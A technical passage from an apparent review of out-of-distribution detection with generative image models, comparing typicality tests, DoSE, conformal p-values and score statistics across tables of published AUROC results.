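| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.848 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.008 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
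| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.548 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.518 | 0.634 |

In the first four rows, the predicted and measured values agree to within about 0.01. The formula is also accurate for some of the brain recordings. Removing all frequencies above 15 Hz gave a one-sided AUROC of 0.016, from which the formula predicts a two-sided AUROC of 0.97. The measured value was 0.975. When two electrodes were swapped, the one-sided AUROC was 0.607 and the two-sided AUROC was 0.521, again as predicted.

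### When the spreads differ

In the last three rows of the table the test did better than the formula allows, and the likely reason is that the OOD likelihoods were more spread out than the training data's. The effect is easiest to see when the two means coincide and the OOD spread is r times the in-distribution spread. Then

two-sided AUROC = (2/π) · arctan r,

which is 0.5 for equal spreads, 0.70 when the OOD spread is double and 0.30 when it is half (own calculation). The CIFAR-100 result fits a spread about 16% wider than CIFAR-10's. For a model of celebrity portraits tested on CIFAR-10, the figures imply a spread about one and a half times as wide, which makes sense for a collection of assorted objects and animals.

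A narrower OOD spread pushes the two-sided AUROC below chance. Bomatter and colleagues trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CelebA portraits, getting a one-sided AUROC of 0.496 and a two-sided AUROC of 0.421. The two-sided figure corresponds to portraits with about 78% of CIFAR-10's spread. The portraits cluster near the middle of the CIFAR-10 range, so the test rates them as more typical than the average CIFAR-10 image.

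Skewed likelihoods can lower the two-sided score's AUROC more than unequal spreads can. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and got a one-sided AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN. The formula predicts 0.96 for the two-sided score, but they measured 0.76, which is lower than any pair of normal distributions centred this way could produce. In 24% of pairs the CIFAR-10 image was further from the centre than the SVHN image, but in only 2% was it the more likely of the two. So in at least 22% of pairs the CIFAR-10 image was further out on the low-likelihood side (own calculation). The two-sided score fell short of the prediction because the training data had a long tail of very unlikely images, and a symmetric margin wide enough to accept them also accepts many SVHN images on the high-likelihood side.

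### What a good AUROC can hide

A shift of two standard deviations gives a two-sided AUROC of 0.855, but the test catches only 28% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows other shifts under the same assumptions of normally distributed likelihoods and equal spreads (own calculation).

| Shift in standard deviations | Two-sided AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
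|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.855 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.967 | 85% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.995 | 98% | 92% |

Catching half of the OOD inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.93, and catching 90% requires about 0.994. The test is weak partly because it splits its false alarms between two tails. At a shift of two standard deviations, it catches 28% of OOD inputs. A one-sided test in the correct direction would catch 37%, but the developer would have to know that direction in advance.

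By this estimate, Glow's 0.870 on SVHN corresponds to a detection rate of about 31% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Nalisnick and colleagues' results for pairs implied 19%, so the test misses most SVHN images by either figure.

Real detection rates at strict thresholds may be even lower, because the most extreme scores often belong to in-distribution images. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images by typicality, the least typical images were all from CIFAR-10. Many showed simple objects on uniform backgrounds, to which the model assigns extremely high likelihoods. CIFAR-10 supplied both the most likely and the least likely images, so a strict threshold flags CIFAR-10 images first. Morningstar and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with Glow, where the false alarms were a mix of images with uniform backgrounds and images with noisy ones.

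### Results on image pairs

Several groups have run the plain typicality test on single CIFAR-10 images. The table lists their AUROCs, with the one-sided score on SVHN for comparison.

| Source | Model | SVHN, one-sided | SVHN, two-sided | CIFAR-100, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | VAE, 64 latent dimensions | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
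| Wang and colleagues | VAE, 512 latent dimensions | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian fitted to pixels | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | Glow | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | PixelCNN++ (two models) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Glow (two models) | 0.06 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.55 |
| Bergamin and colleagues | Hierarchical VAE | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
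| Bomatter and colleagues | Continuous flow | 0.11 | 0.79 | not tested |

On SVHN, the second threshold raises every model's AUROC from far below chance, though how well it works depends on the model. Nothing helps much on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC didn't exceed 0.59 even though Wang and colleagues had removed the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. These likelihoods depend little on what an image shows when the photographs are of the same general kind. Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.501 on CIFAR-10 images turned upside down.

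Results for CelebA as the OOD set depend heavily on how researchers shrink the portraits, which papers often don't report. Bergamin and colleagues tried three standard resizing methods with one Glow model. The two-sided AUROC was 0.39 with bilinear interpolation (which blurs the image slightly), 0.62 with the sharper Lanczos method and 0.89 with nearest-neighbour sampling (which leaves jagged edges), so the test was partly detecting the resizing. Morningstar and colleagues' 0.848 for this pair is close to the nearest-neighbour result, and the 0.421 from the 2026 continuous flow is close to the bilinear one.

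Results varied just as widely with CelebA as the training set. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.98 with Glow in 2020, 0.69 to 0.81 with Wang and colleagues' models, and 0.66 with the continuous flow in 2026. The newer, more flexible model did not improve the test here.

The 2026 experiments also included CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The average AUROC was 0.69 for the typicality test and 0.59 for the one-sided test. Both tests detected added noise easily. On images with lowered contrast, the one-sided test scored far below chance (0.19), while the typicality test scored 0.69, as the formula predicts. For fog, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, the typicality test scored between 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

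### Similar likelihood, different detector

Bergamin and colleagues found that how well a model fits its training distribution doesn't reliably predict the quality of a detector built on it. They trained two Glow models on FashionMNIST that differed in the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. The two models reached almost the same test likelihood, 3.04 bits per dimension with RMSProp and 3.02 with Adam. On single MNIST digits, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.48 with the RMSProp model and 0.70 with the Adam model.

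Training maximizes only a model's average log-likelihood on the training data. Two models with the same average can still differ in how widely the likelihoods scatter around it, or in the density they assign to images outside the training data. The RMSProp model gave digits higher likelihoods than clothes in about 80% of pairs, so the distributions were far from identical. But in at least 32% of pairs, the piece of clothing was further from the centre than the digit, on the low-likelihood side (own calculation). The same kind of long tail worsened the Gaussian's results on CIFAR-10. Testing two images at a time raised the AUROC to 0.62 for the RMSProp model and 0.85 for the Adam model.

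Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also affected the results. A PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.83 with dropout and 0.76 without it. Five hierarchical VAEs with identical settings averaged 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the differences between the other models are probably too large to be chance variation between runs.

On CIFAR-10, scores depended heavily on the architecture but hardly at all on the optimizer, and two checkpoints of the same Glow model differed by only about 0.01. PixelCNN++ had the best likelihood, at 2.94 bits per dimension, but the worst typicality score on SVHN. Glow (3.62) and the hierarchical VAE (3.87) were much better detectors despite their worse likelihoods. Three architectures are too few to establish that detection gets worse as likelihood improves, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer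 the Wrong Questions* (2025) also reports that detection does not improve steadily with test likelihood.

### Does the test work on single inputs?

Researchers began applying the test to single inputs within months of its publication. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) applied it to single images and scored it by AUROC, which became the usual practice. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether it works. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs from general distributions. Bergamin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it "works well" on single inputs, citing Morningstar and colleagues and their own experiments. Morningstar and colleagues had warned, however, that performance degrades noticeably as the batch size falls to 1.

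Much of the disagreement about the two-sided test depends on which dataset pairs are used to compare it with the one-sided test. On SVHN, it raises the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.87. Across a whole benchmark, the result depends mostly on how many pairs are inverted, meaning that the one-sided AUROC is below 0.5, because the second threshold helps on those pairs and usually hurts on the others. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, four of the six pairs were inverted, and the two-sided test ranked above the one-sided test for every model. In Morningstar and colleagues' experiment, only four of the 36 pairs were inverted, and the one-sided test had the better average rank, 2.2 against 2.7.

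For a developer who needs a low false-alarm rate, the sceptics have the better case on natural images. The test reliably catches some large shifts, such as heavy noise, or photographs given to a model trained on house numbers. But even on SVHN, its celebrated success, the test probably misses about two-thirds of the OOD images at a 1% false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-100 it would detect between 2% and 3% of them, barely more than the false-alarm rate (own calculation from the AUROC).

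Another objection would apply even to better models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that typicality has much the same problems as density, and gives the example of a model that learns the frequency of every dog breed separately and so makes each dog look 100 times more unusual than any cat. If half of the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, and each cat picture has 100 times the density of each dog picture, the entropy lies midway between the two groups on the log scale, 2.3 nats from both, where there are no training pictures. An unfamiliar object with ten times the density of a dog picture would match the entropy exactly, and the test would rate it as more typical than every cat and dog in the training set (own calculation).

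## Scoring several summary statistics together: density-of-states estimation

In the 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian, a point whose first coordinate is about 55.4 and whose other coordinates are all zero has a squared norm of 3,072. Its negative log-likelihood therefore equals the entropy, so it passes the typicality test. But the largest coordinate of a random draw is usually around 3.7 in absolute value, and the chance that any coordinate reaches 55.4 is less than one in 10⁶⁶⁵ (own calculation). Testing a larger batch of such points doesn't help, because their average negative log-likelihood also equals the entropy.

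The test misses this point because it reduces 3,072 numbers to one. All inputs with a given likelihood under this Gaussian lie on a sphere, and the test gives them all the same score. Other single statistics can also miss outliers. Morningstar and colleagues compared the origin with 100,000 draws from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The origin's norm, log-likelihood and largest coordinate are all far from those of the draws, but its first coordinate is zero, which is at the center of the draws' values.

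The density-of-states estimator (DoSE) computes several summary statistics for each input and scores the input by how common those values are in the training data.

### Counting states

The term "density of states" comes from statistical physics, where it means the number of states with a given energy. How often a particle has that energy depends on both this number and the probability of each such state.

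For the standard Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood plays the part of the energy. Let v = ½‖x‖² be the amount by which it exceeds its value at the origin. The density of v is

p(v) = v^(d/2 − 1) · e^(−v) / Γ(d/2),

where Γ(d/2) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The factor e^(−v) is the relative density of a single point, which falls as v rises. The factor v^(d/2 − 1) measures how much room there is at that value, and in high dimensions it grows extremely fast. For d = 3,072 the product is zero at the origin and peaks at v = 1,535, in the thin shell described earlier.

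Nobody can derive such a formula for a deep generative model, so DoSE estimates the curve from data. It estimates the whole product, which is how often in-distribution inputs take each value, rather than the count of states alone.

If DoSE used the log-likelihood as its only statistic, it would be close to the typicality test, except that it uses the shape of the training histogram instead of the distance from its mean. This partly solves the problem with the model that gives every cat picture 100 times the density of every dog picture. The histogram has two peaks, 2.3 nats on either side of the entropy. With 10,000 training pictures and a standard smoothing rule, the estimated density at the entropy is about five billionths of the density at either peak (own calculation), so DoSE would score an unfamiliar object at that point as very suspicious. An unfamiliar object with the same density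 as a dog would still pass.

### The procedure

1. Train a generative model, holding out part of the training data. Morningstar and colleagues held out 10%.
2. Compute each summary statistic for every training input.
3. Estimate how common the values are, either with a separate density estimate for each statistic or with a one-class support vector machine (SVM) for all of them together.
4. Score the training inputs and the held-out inputs, and check that the two sets of scores agree.
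5. Choose what share of held-out inputs to reject, and set the threshold accordingly.

The first option in step 3 is a kernel density estimate (KDE), which is a smoothed histogram. It places a narrow bell curve on each training value and averages the curves:

f(t) = (1 / nh) · Σ φ( (t − T(xᵢ)) / h ),

where T is the statistic, n the number of training inputs, φ the standard normal density and h the bandwidth, which sets the width of the curves. The DoSE score of an input is the sum of log f over all the statistics, and a low sum is suspicious.

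A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the training data in the space of all the statistics. Because the raw statistics have very different variances, Morningstar and colleagues first whiten them, rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Step 4 guards against memorization, which would make DoSE treat ordinary new images as rare. Morningstar and colleagues found that both their VAEs and their Glow models memorized a great deal by default. To reduce this, they penalized large weights in Glow and began training the VAEs with a very strong penalty on informative latent codes, which they relaxed gradually. The mismatch between training and held-out scores then fell to around 1% for most models. They present DoSE as a method for any existing model, but an off-the-shelf model may not have been trained with these precautions. Fitting the density estimates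 to held-out data is a simpler safeguard if there is enough of it. Bomatter and colleagues tried this with their continuous flow and found no consistent change in AUROC.

For a normalizing flow, DoSE requires almost no more computation than the typicality test, because computing the likelihood already produces the other statistics. Computing the likelihood can itself be slow. The continuous flow took about six minutes per 1,000 images, so processing the 10,000 random training images to which Bomatter and colleagues fitted their density estimates would take about an hour (own calculation).

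### The statistics

A VAE offers many candidates. Its encoder turns an input into a distribution over latent codes, called the posterior, and its prior describes how codes are distributed overall. Morningstar and colleagues used five statistics:

- the cross-entropy between posterior and prior, which is high when the input's codes are unusual
- the entropy of the posterior, which is high when the encoder leaves the code uncertain
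- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how much information the code carries about the input
- the average log-likelihood of the input given its codes, which measures how well the decoder reconstructs it
- an estimate of the input's overall log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes.

Some of these statistics require random sampling. The random seed was derived from the input so that the same image always gets the same score.

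Glow provides only three statistics: the log-likelihood, the log-probability of the latent code, and the log-determinant of the Jacobian (the log of the volume factor). An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN has neither a latent code nor a volume factor, so the last two are unavailable. Bergamin and colleagues object to DoSE partly for this reason, and prefer statistics that can be computed for any differentiable model.

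### Where the theory stops

Morningstar and colleagues motivate DoSE with the bound quoted earlier on how often in-distribution inputs fall outside the typical set. For a single input from the true distribution p, scored by q, that probability is at most the squared KL divergence plus the variance of log q(x), all divided by ε². The gap −log q(x) − H has mean KL(p, q) and variance Var[log q(x)], so its mean square is the squared divergence plus the variance. The bound then follows from applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, to the squared gap.

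Maximum-likelihood training reduces the divergence but not the variance, which leaves the bound loose for single inputs. Morningstar and colleagues conclude that a good q for OOD detection need not be the best-fitting model and could come from summary statistics instead. The bound also rules out constant statistics, because they make the divergence infinite, and density estimates with zero bandwidth, because their variance is too high.

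The bound is only a rough guide, though. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with a perfect model, it guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate only with a margin of 392 nats, although 101 nats is enough (own calculation). It also requires the entropy of the true distribution, which is unknown for photographs. Morningstar and colleagues substituted the average negative log-likelihood of the training data and computed the bound for each statistic. The results did not distinguish between several of the statistics, so they could not pick the most informative one and used them all.

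Two other problems limit how well the bound justifies the method. DoSE estimates the density of a statistic's values, not of images, so comparing its log densities with the entropy of images has no clear meaning unless the statistic preserves that scale. The bound also limits only how many in-distribution inputs fall outside the margin. It doesn't cover OOD inputs, so even a tight bound doesn't guarantee that DoSE detects them, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

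### Splitting a flow's likelihood

The clearest argument for using several statistics comes from flows. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent term and the log-determinant, so it doesn't change if OOD data raise one and lower the other by the same amount.

If we plot the latent term against the log-determinant, inputs with equal likelihood lie on a line with slope −1. The one-sided likelihood test accepts everything on one side of such a line, and the typicality test accepts the strip between two of them. Training data cluster in one part of this strip, but OOD data can lie in the strip far from the cluster. DoSE rejects such OOD data because it accepts only the region around the cluster.

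As a toy example, suppose the two terms are independent and normal with equal spreads, and OOD data raise one by three standard deviations and lower the other by three. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the typicality test flags 1% of the OOD inputs, no more than chance, while a test of the distance from the centre of the cloud flags about 91% (own calculation).

Something like this happens with Glow trained on CelebA portraits and tested on CIFAR-10, where the typicality test had an AUROC of only 0.634 on single images. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this failure to a limitation of the models. Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms separately and found that the CIFAR-10 images were clearly displaced from the portraits, but in the direction that leaves the sum of the terms unchanged. Using the same models, DoSE reached 0.861 with density estimates and 0.949 with the SVM, so the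 test was at least partly at fault.

Splitting the log-likelihood into a latent term and a volume term helps only if the volume term varies between inputs. In the simplified Glow of the 2018 analysis, the volume term is the same for every input, so the log-likelihood is the latent term plus a constant. The three statistics together then carry no more information than the log-likelihood alone, and DoSE has no more information than the typicality test.

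### Results from 2020

Morningstar and colleagues compared all the methods on the same trained models, with five training runs per dataset. The table gives AUROCs for single inputs. The model is a VAE for FashionMNIST and Glow for the other datasets.

| Training data | OOD images | Typicality | DoSE, KDE | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
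| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CelebA | ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| CelebA | CelebA, mirrored | 0.526 | 0.945 | 0.985 |

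Across the whole benchmark, both versions of DoSE had an average rank of 1.2, against 2.2 for the one-sided test, the best of the other methods. By the same rough conversion used for the typicality test, DoSE's AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN corresponds to catching about 70% of SVHN images at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 31% (own calculation). For a model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, both versions did slightly worse than the one-sided test, which scored 0.990.

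CIFAR-100 remains almost undetectable. The extra statistics come from the same model of pixels as the likelihood, and apparently none of them varies much with the objects in a photograph. Turning CIFAR-10 images upside down makes hardly any difference either.

The last row is odd because a mirrored portrait still looks like an ordinary portrait, yet the SVM version ranked the mirrored image as more suspicious in 98.5% of random pairs. Mirrored photographs from CIFAR-10 scored at chance. One possible explanation is that the researchers cropped or shrank the portraits slightly asymmetrically. Mirroring would reverse that asymmetry, and a sensitive detector could pick it up. If so, some of DoSE's success with the CelebA model may also come from image processing and not from what the images show. This is plausible because the single-input typicality scores also varied with the resizing method.

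### Useless and misleading statistics

A developer without OOD data can't check which statistics are worth including, so Morningstar and colleagues tested how much useless ones reduce detection performance. They used FashionMNIST as training data and MNIST as the OOD set, and simulated useless statistics by drawing random values from the same distribution for both datasets. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by only 1%, and adding about 300,000 lowered it by 0.04.

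They also simulated misleading statistics, which give every OOD image the most typical value possible. It took far fewer of these to reduce performance. With density estimates, about 80 lowered the AUROC by 1%, and the SVM version deteriorated noticeably with roughly 20. DoSE did not fall below the competing methods until around 300 were added. They concluded that the statistics may not need to be chosen very carefully.

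That conclusion probably depends on the easy pair of datasets. Each useless statistic adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats to the score, and 300,000 of them together add noise with a standard deviation of nearly 390 nats. The AUROC could stay near 0.96 under that much noise only if the digits already scored roughly 1,000 nats below the clothes (own calculation). Few harder pairs are likely to have such a large gap. Suppose a detector uses three independent, normally distributed statistics, its scores are equally spread for both datasets, and its AUROC is 0.861, as in the KDE result for CelebA against CIFAR-10. Adding nine useless statistics would double the standard deviation of its scores and lower the AUROC to about 0.71 (own calculation).

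The experiment also can't show whether the list contains a statistic that responds to a given kind of OOD input. For example, a flow can model the standard Gaussian exactly by leaving every input unchanged. Its log-determinant is then always zero and its latent term equals the log-likelihood, so all three Glow statistics have typical values for the point with one coordinate at 55.4. A fourth statistic, the largest coordinate, would detect this point, but a developer would have to think of including it in advance.

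### Correlated statistics

Summing the statistics' log densities gives a true joint log density only if the statistics are independent, an assumption Morningstar and colleagues acknowledge. The statistics they use violate it by construction. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of its other two statistics, and the VAE's KL divergence is its cross-entropy minus its entropy. The score therefore counts the same evidence more than once.

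For Glow, the double counting works against the purpose of the method. Suppose again that the latent term and the log-determinant are independent and normal, with equal spreads. Adding the log-likelihood as a third statistic makes the score count a squared shift in the sum twice as heavily as an equally large squared shift that leaves the sum unchanged (own calculation). But the typicality test misses the second kind of shift. Without the log-likelihood, the score would weight the two equally in this case.

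Multiplying separate densities also misses unusual combinations. For example, if two statistics have a correlation of 0.9, an input that is two standard deviations high on both is mildly unusual, while an input that is two high on one and two low on the other is much more unusual. Accounting for the correlation, the first is 2.1 standard deviations from the centre and the second is 8.9 (own calculation). The product gives both inputs the same score because each value is equally common on its own.

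The SVM version considers the statistics together, so it can use their correlation. This may be why it did so much better than density estimates on CelebA against CIFAR-10, although it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Glow's three statistics contain only two independent quantities, so after rotation the third component has no variance beyond rounding error. In the SVM version, whitening would scale that error up to the size of the real signal unless the developer drops the redundant component first.

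This lowers the detection rate but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, because the threshold comes from the scores of held-out data, which already include any double counting.

A density estimate also ignores the direction of a deviation. This is necessary for Glow's statistics, since OOD inputs can raise or lower them, but it wastes information when a statistic only increases on OOD inputs. Bergamin and colleagues make this criticism and add that the KDE requires choosing a bandwidth. They combine one-sided statistics by Fisher's method instead. Bomatter and colleagues measured how much performance this loses on two statistics of their own, for which only high values suggest an OOD input. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, combining them with density estimates gave an AUROC of 0.915, while taking whichever statistic was more extreme on the high side gave 0.946.

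### The 2026 retest

Most of DoSE's advantage disappeared when Bomatter and colleagues applied the KDE version to continuous flows. A continuous flow has no single log-determinant, so they used the equivalent integral along the path from image to noise. The table compares their results with those for Glow.

| Training data | OOD images | Glow: typicality → DoSE | Continuous flow: typicality → DoSE |
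|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.870 → 0.973 | 0.790 → 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.848 → 0.976 | 0.421 → 0.432 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.970 → 0.988 | 0.954 → 0.984 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.634 → 0.861 | 0.688 → 0.717 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.982 → 0.993 | 0.656 → 0.776 |

DoSE still beat the typicality test on all five pairs, but its margin was 0.03 or less on three of them, compared with 0.10 to 0.23 on the same pairs in the Glow results. The models differ in architecture and training objective, and the groups may have resized the portraits differently, so it is hard to say which difference explains the smaller gains. The 2020 figures are not a reliable guide to results with a modern flow.

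The gain was larger on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the average AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.78. Much of the increase came from blur, with DoSE scoring 0.82 on Gaussian blur and 0.79 on zoom blur, up from 0.68 and 0.61. JPEG compression rose from slightly below chance to 0.65, but fog stayed at chance (0.49).

DoSE also has the same trouble with simple and complicated images as the typicality test. Its scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images depend strongly on how well each image compresses as a PNG file, a rough measure of visual complexity. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the 150 that DoSE scored as most suspicious were again mostly from CIFAR-10, so the 70% estimate for Glow on SVHN may be too high for other flows. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* applies the same three statistics to brain recordings.

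Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, keep DoSE's density estimate but change the statistics. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model can also be run in reverse, which takes an image along a path to pure noise. Their method, DiffPath, measures how fast the image changes along this path and how sharply the path bends. Their theory implies that these quantities differ between distributions but doesn't predict which distribution will have the higher values, so they fit a KDE to the values for the training data, as DoSE does.

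DiffPath uses one diffusion model trained on ImageNet for every task, and only the density estimate has to change with the training data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 and the bending alone 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. DiffPath is still sensitive to image size, though. Bomatter and colleagues point out that its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when Heng and colleagues enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones.

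## Combining tests through p-values and controlling false alarms

DoSE puts different statistics on a common scale by estimating a density for each one. P-values do this more simply. An input's p-value is the probability that an in-distribution input would look at least as suspicious, so it lies between 0 and 1 for any statistic, and low values are suspicious. P-values also let a developer combine tests with standard formulas and limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs.

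### From a score to a p-value

A developer can turn any score T for which high values are suspicious into a p-value by ranking the new input x against n held-out inputs:

p = (1 + number of held-out inputs with a score of at least T(x)) / (n + 1).

If 119 of 3,000 held-out images score at least as high as x, then the conformal p-value of x is 120/3,001, or about 0.04. An in-distribution x is equally likely to take any of the 3,001 places in the ranking, so its p-value is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that this guarantee holds for any scoring model, however poor. The held-out inputs must come from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs, and the model must not have trained on them. Converting scores to p-values keeps their order, so it doesn't improve a detector's AUROC.

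The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.00033 for 3,000 held-out images. An input far more extreme than all of them gets the same p-value as one only slightly more extreme. Bergamin and colleagues used 3,000 held-out images but left out the two 1s in the formula, so their p-values can be exactly zero, which no sample of 3,000 can justify. The zeros probably caused problems later in their experiments.

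### The score statistic

Bergamin and colleagues combine the typicality test with a classical test that C. R. Rao published in 1948. It uses the gradient g = ∇_θ log p_θ(x), which shows how the model's parameters θ would have to change to make x more likely. At the end of training these gradients roughly average out to zero over the training data, so a large gradient suggests that x doesn't fit. The score statistic is

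S(x) = gᵀ I(θ)⁻¹ g, where I(θ) = E[g gᵀ].

Dividing by the Fisher information matrix, I(θ), corrects for some parameters having much larger gradients than others, even on ordinary inputs. The related likelihood-ratio, Wald and gradient tests require refitting the model to the new input. Bergamin and colleagues tried to approximate the Wald and gradient tests with a few optimization steps, but the results were unstable.

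The full matrix is far too large for a deep model. Dauncey and colleagues calculate that it would take about 7,700 terabytes for their Glow model, which has 44 million parameters. The crudest substitute is the identity matrix, which reduces S to the squared length of the gradient. The other option keeps only the diagonal:

S(x) ≈ Σ gᵢ² / (Dᵢ + 10⁻⁸),

where Dᵢ is the average of gᵢ² over the training data.

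The diagonal version is much more reliable. For a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, normally an easy pair, the gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.267 and the diagonal version 0.954. For a hierarchical VAE, the AUROCs were 0.101 and 0.986. The diagonal is still a rough approximation. In the parts of the matrix that Dauncey and colleagues could compute, diagonal entries were only about five times as large as the others, and each row has 44 million others. They also note that the constant 10⁻⁸ outweighs the squared gradients in any layer where they are much smaller.

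### Fisher's method

If a p-value is uniformly distributed, −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. For k independent tests, the sum

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_k)

therefore has 2k degrees of freedom, and a high value is suspicious. This is Fisher's method. Suppose the typicality test gives an image a p-value of 0.04 and the score statistic gives it 0.03. Then X² = 6.44 + 7.01 = 13.45, and on a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom the combined p-value is about 0.009. Neither test would flag the image at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the combination does.

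The method can also weaken a clear result. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.5 combine to 0.031. If one test gives no evidence either way, with a p-value of 0.5, the other needs a p-value of 0.0026 or lower for the combination to reject at 1% (own calculation).

The chi-squared distribution applies only if the two p-values are independent for in-distribution inputs. Bergamin and colleagues checked this on a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. The correlation between the two statistics on held-out images was −0.014, and the histogram of X² for in-distribution images matched the chi-squared curve. The histogram is the better evidence, but both checks cover only one kind of model on one dataset.

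A near-zero correlation between the two statistics is weak evidence that they are independent, because the typicality test is two-sided. Take the 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian and a model whose only parameters are its means. For one input, the score statistic is ‖x‖² and the typicality gap is ½ | ‖x‖² − 3,072 |, so the first determines the second. Yet their correlation is only about 0.02, because the gap is large both when the norm is too high and when it is too low. In this case, Fisher's method would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% instead of the intended 1% (own calculation).

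A developer can avoid the assumption by treating X² as another score and ranking it against a second held-out set. The resulting p-value is valid even if the two tests are dependent, though it can't fall below 1/(n + 1).

### Do the two tests complement each other?

Bergamin and colleagues argue that each test can detect inputs the other misses, and give two examples in the same Gaussian model. In the first, the OOD inputs are ordinary draws with each coordinate replaced by its absolute value. This leaves the norm unchanged, so the typicality test can't detect the change. For two inputs, the score statistic is proportional to ‖x₁ + x₂‖², which is unusually large here because positive coordinates never cancel. In 3,072 dimensions it lies about 25 standard deviations above its in-distribution mean (own calculation). In the second example, the OOD input is the origin. Its score statistic is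 zero, the lowest possible value, so the score test doesn't flag it, but the typicality test easily rejects it.

The first example needs two inputs. With one, nothing cancels, the score statistic is ‖x‖², and the all-positive input passes both tests. Both statistics then depend only on the norm. The typicality test rejects norms that are too large or too small, while the score test rejects only those that are too large, so for a single input in this model the score test is the same as the one-sided likelihood test. Combining the typicality and score tests makes it easier to detect inputs with low likelihood and harder to detect inputs with high likelihood, which typicality tests were designed to catch.

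Deep models have many more kinds of parameters, and that partly rescues the argument. Suppose the Gaussian model also learns a variance for each coordinate. The score statistic becomes

S(x) = Σ [ xⱼ² + ½ (xⱼ² − 1)² ],

which averages 6,144 for ordinary draws. The point with one coordinate at 55.4 and the rest at zero, which passes the typicality test, now scores about 4.7 million. The origin scores 1,536, too low for a one-sided test to flag, but the typicality test catches it (own calculation). So the tests can complement each other on single inputs, depending on what the model's parameters describe. The all-positive input still passes both.

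### Results by model

The table gives AUROCs for one input, then for two inputs judged together. The last column combines the same two statistics by adding their log densities, as DoSE does.

| Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST against MNIST** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++, dropout | 0.831 → 0.951 | 0.882 → 0.983 | 0.937 → 0.993 | 0.882 → 0.991 |
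| PixelCNN++, no dropout | 0.758 → 0.908 | 0.938 → 0.985 | 0.954 → 0.992 | 0.938 → 0.992 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 → 0.619 | 0.911 → 0.959 | 0.860 → 0.919 | 0.890 → 0.720 |
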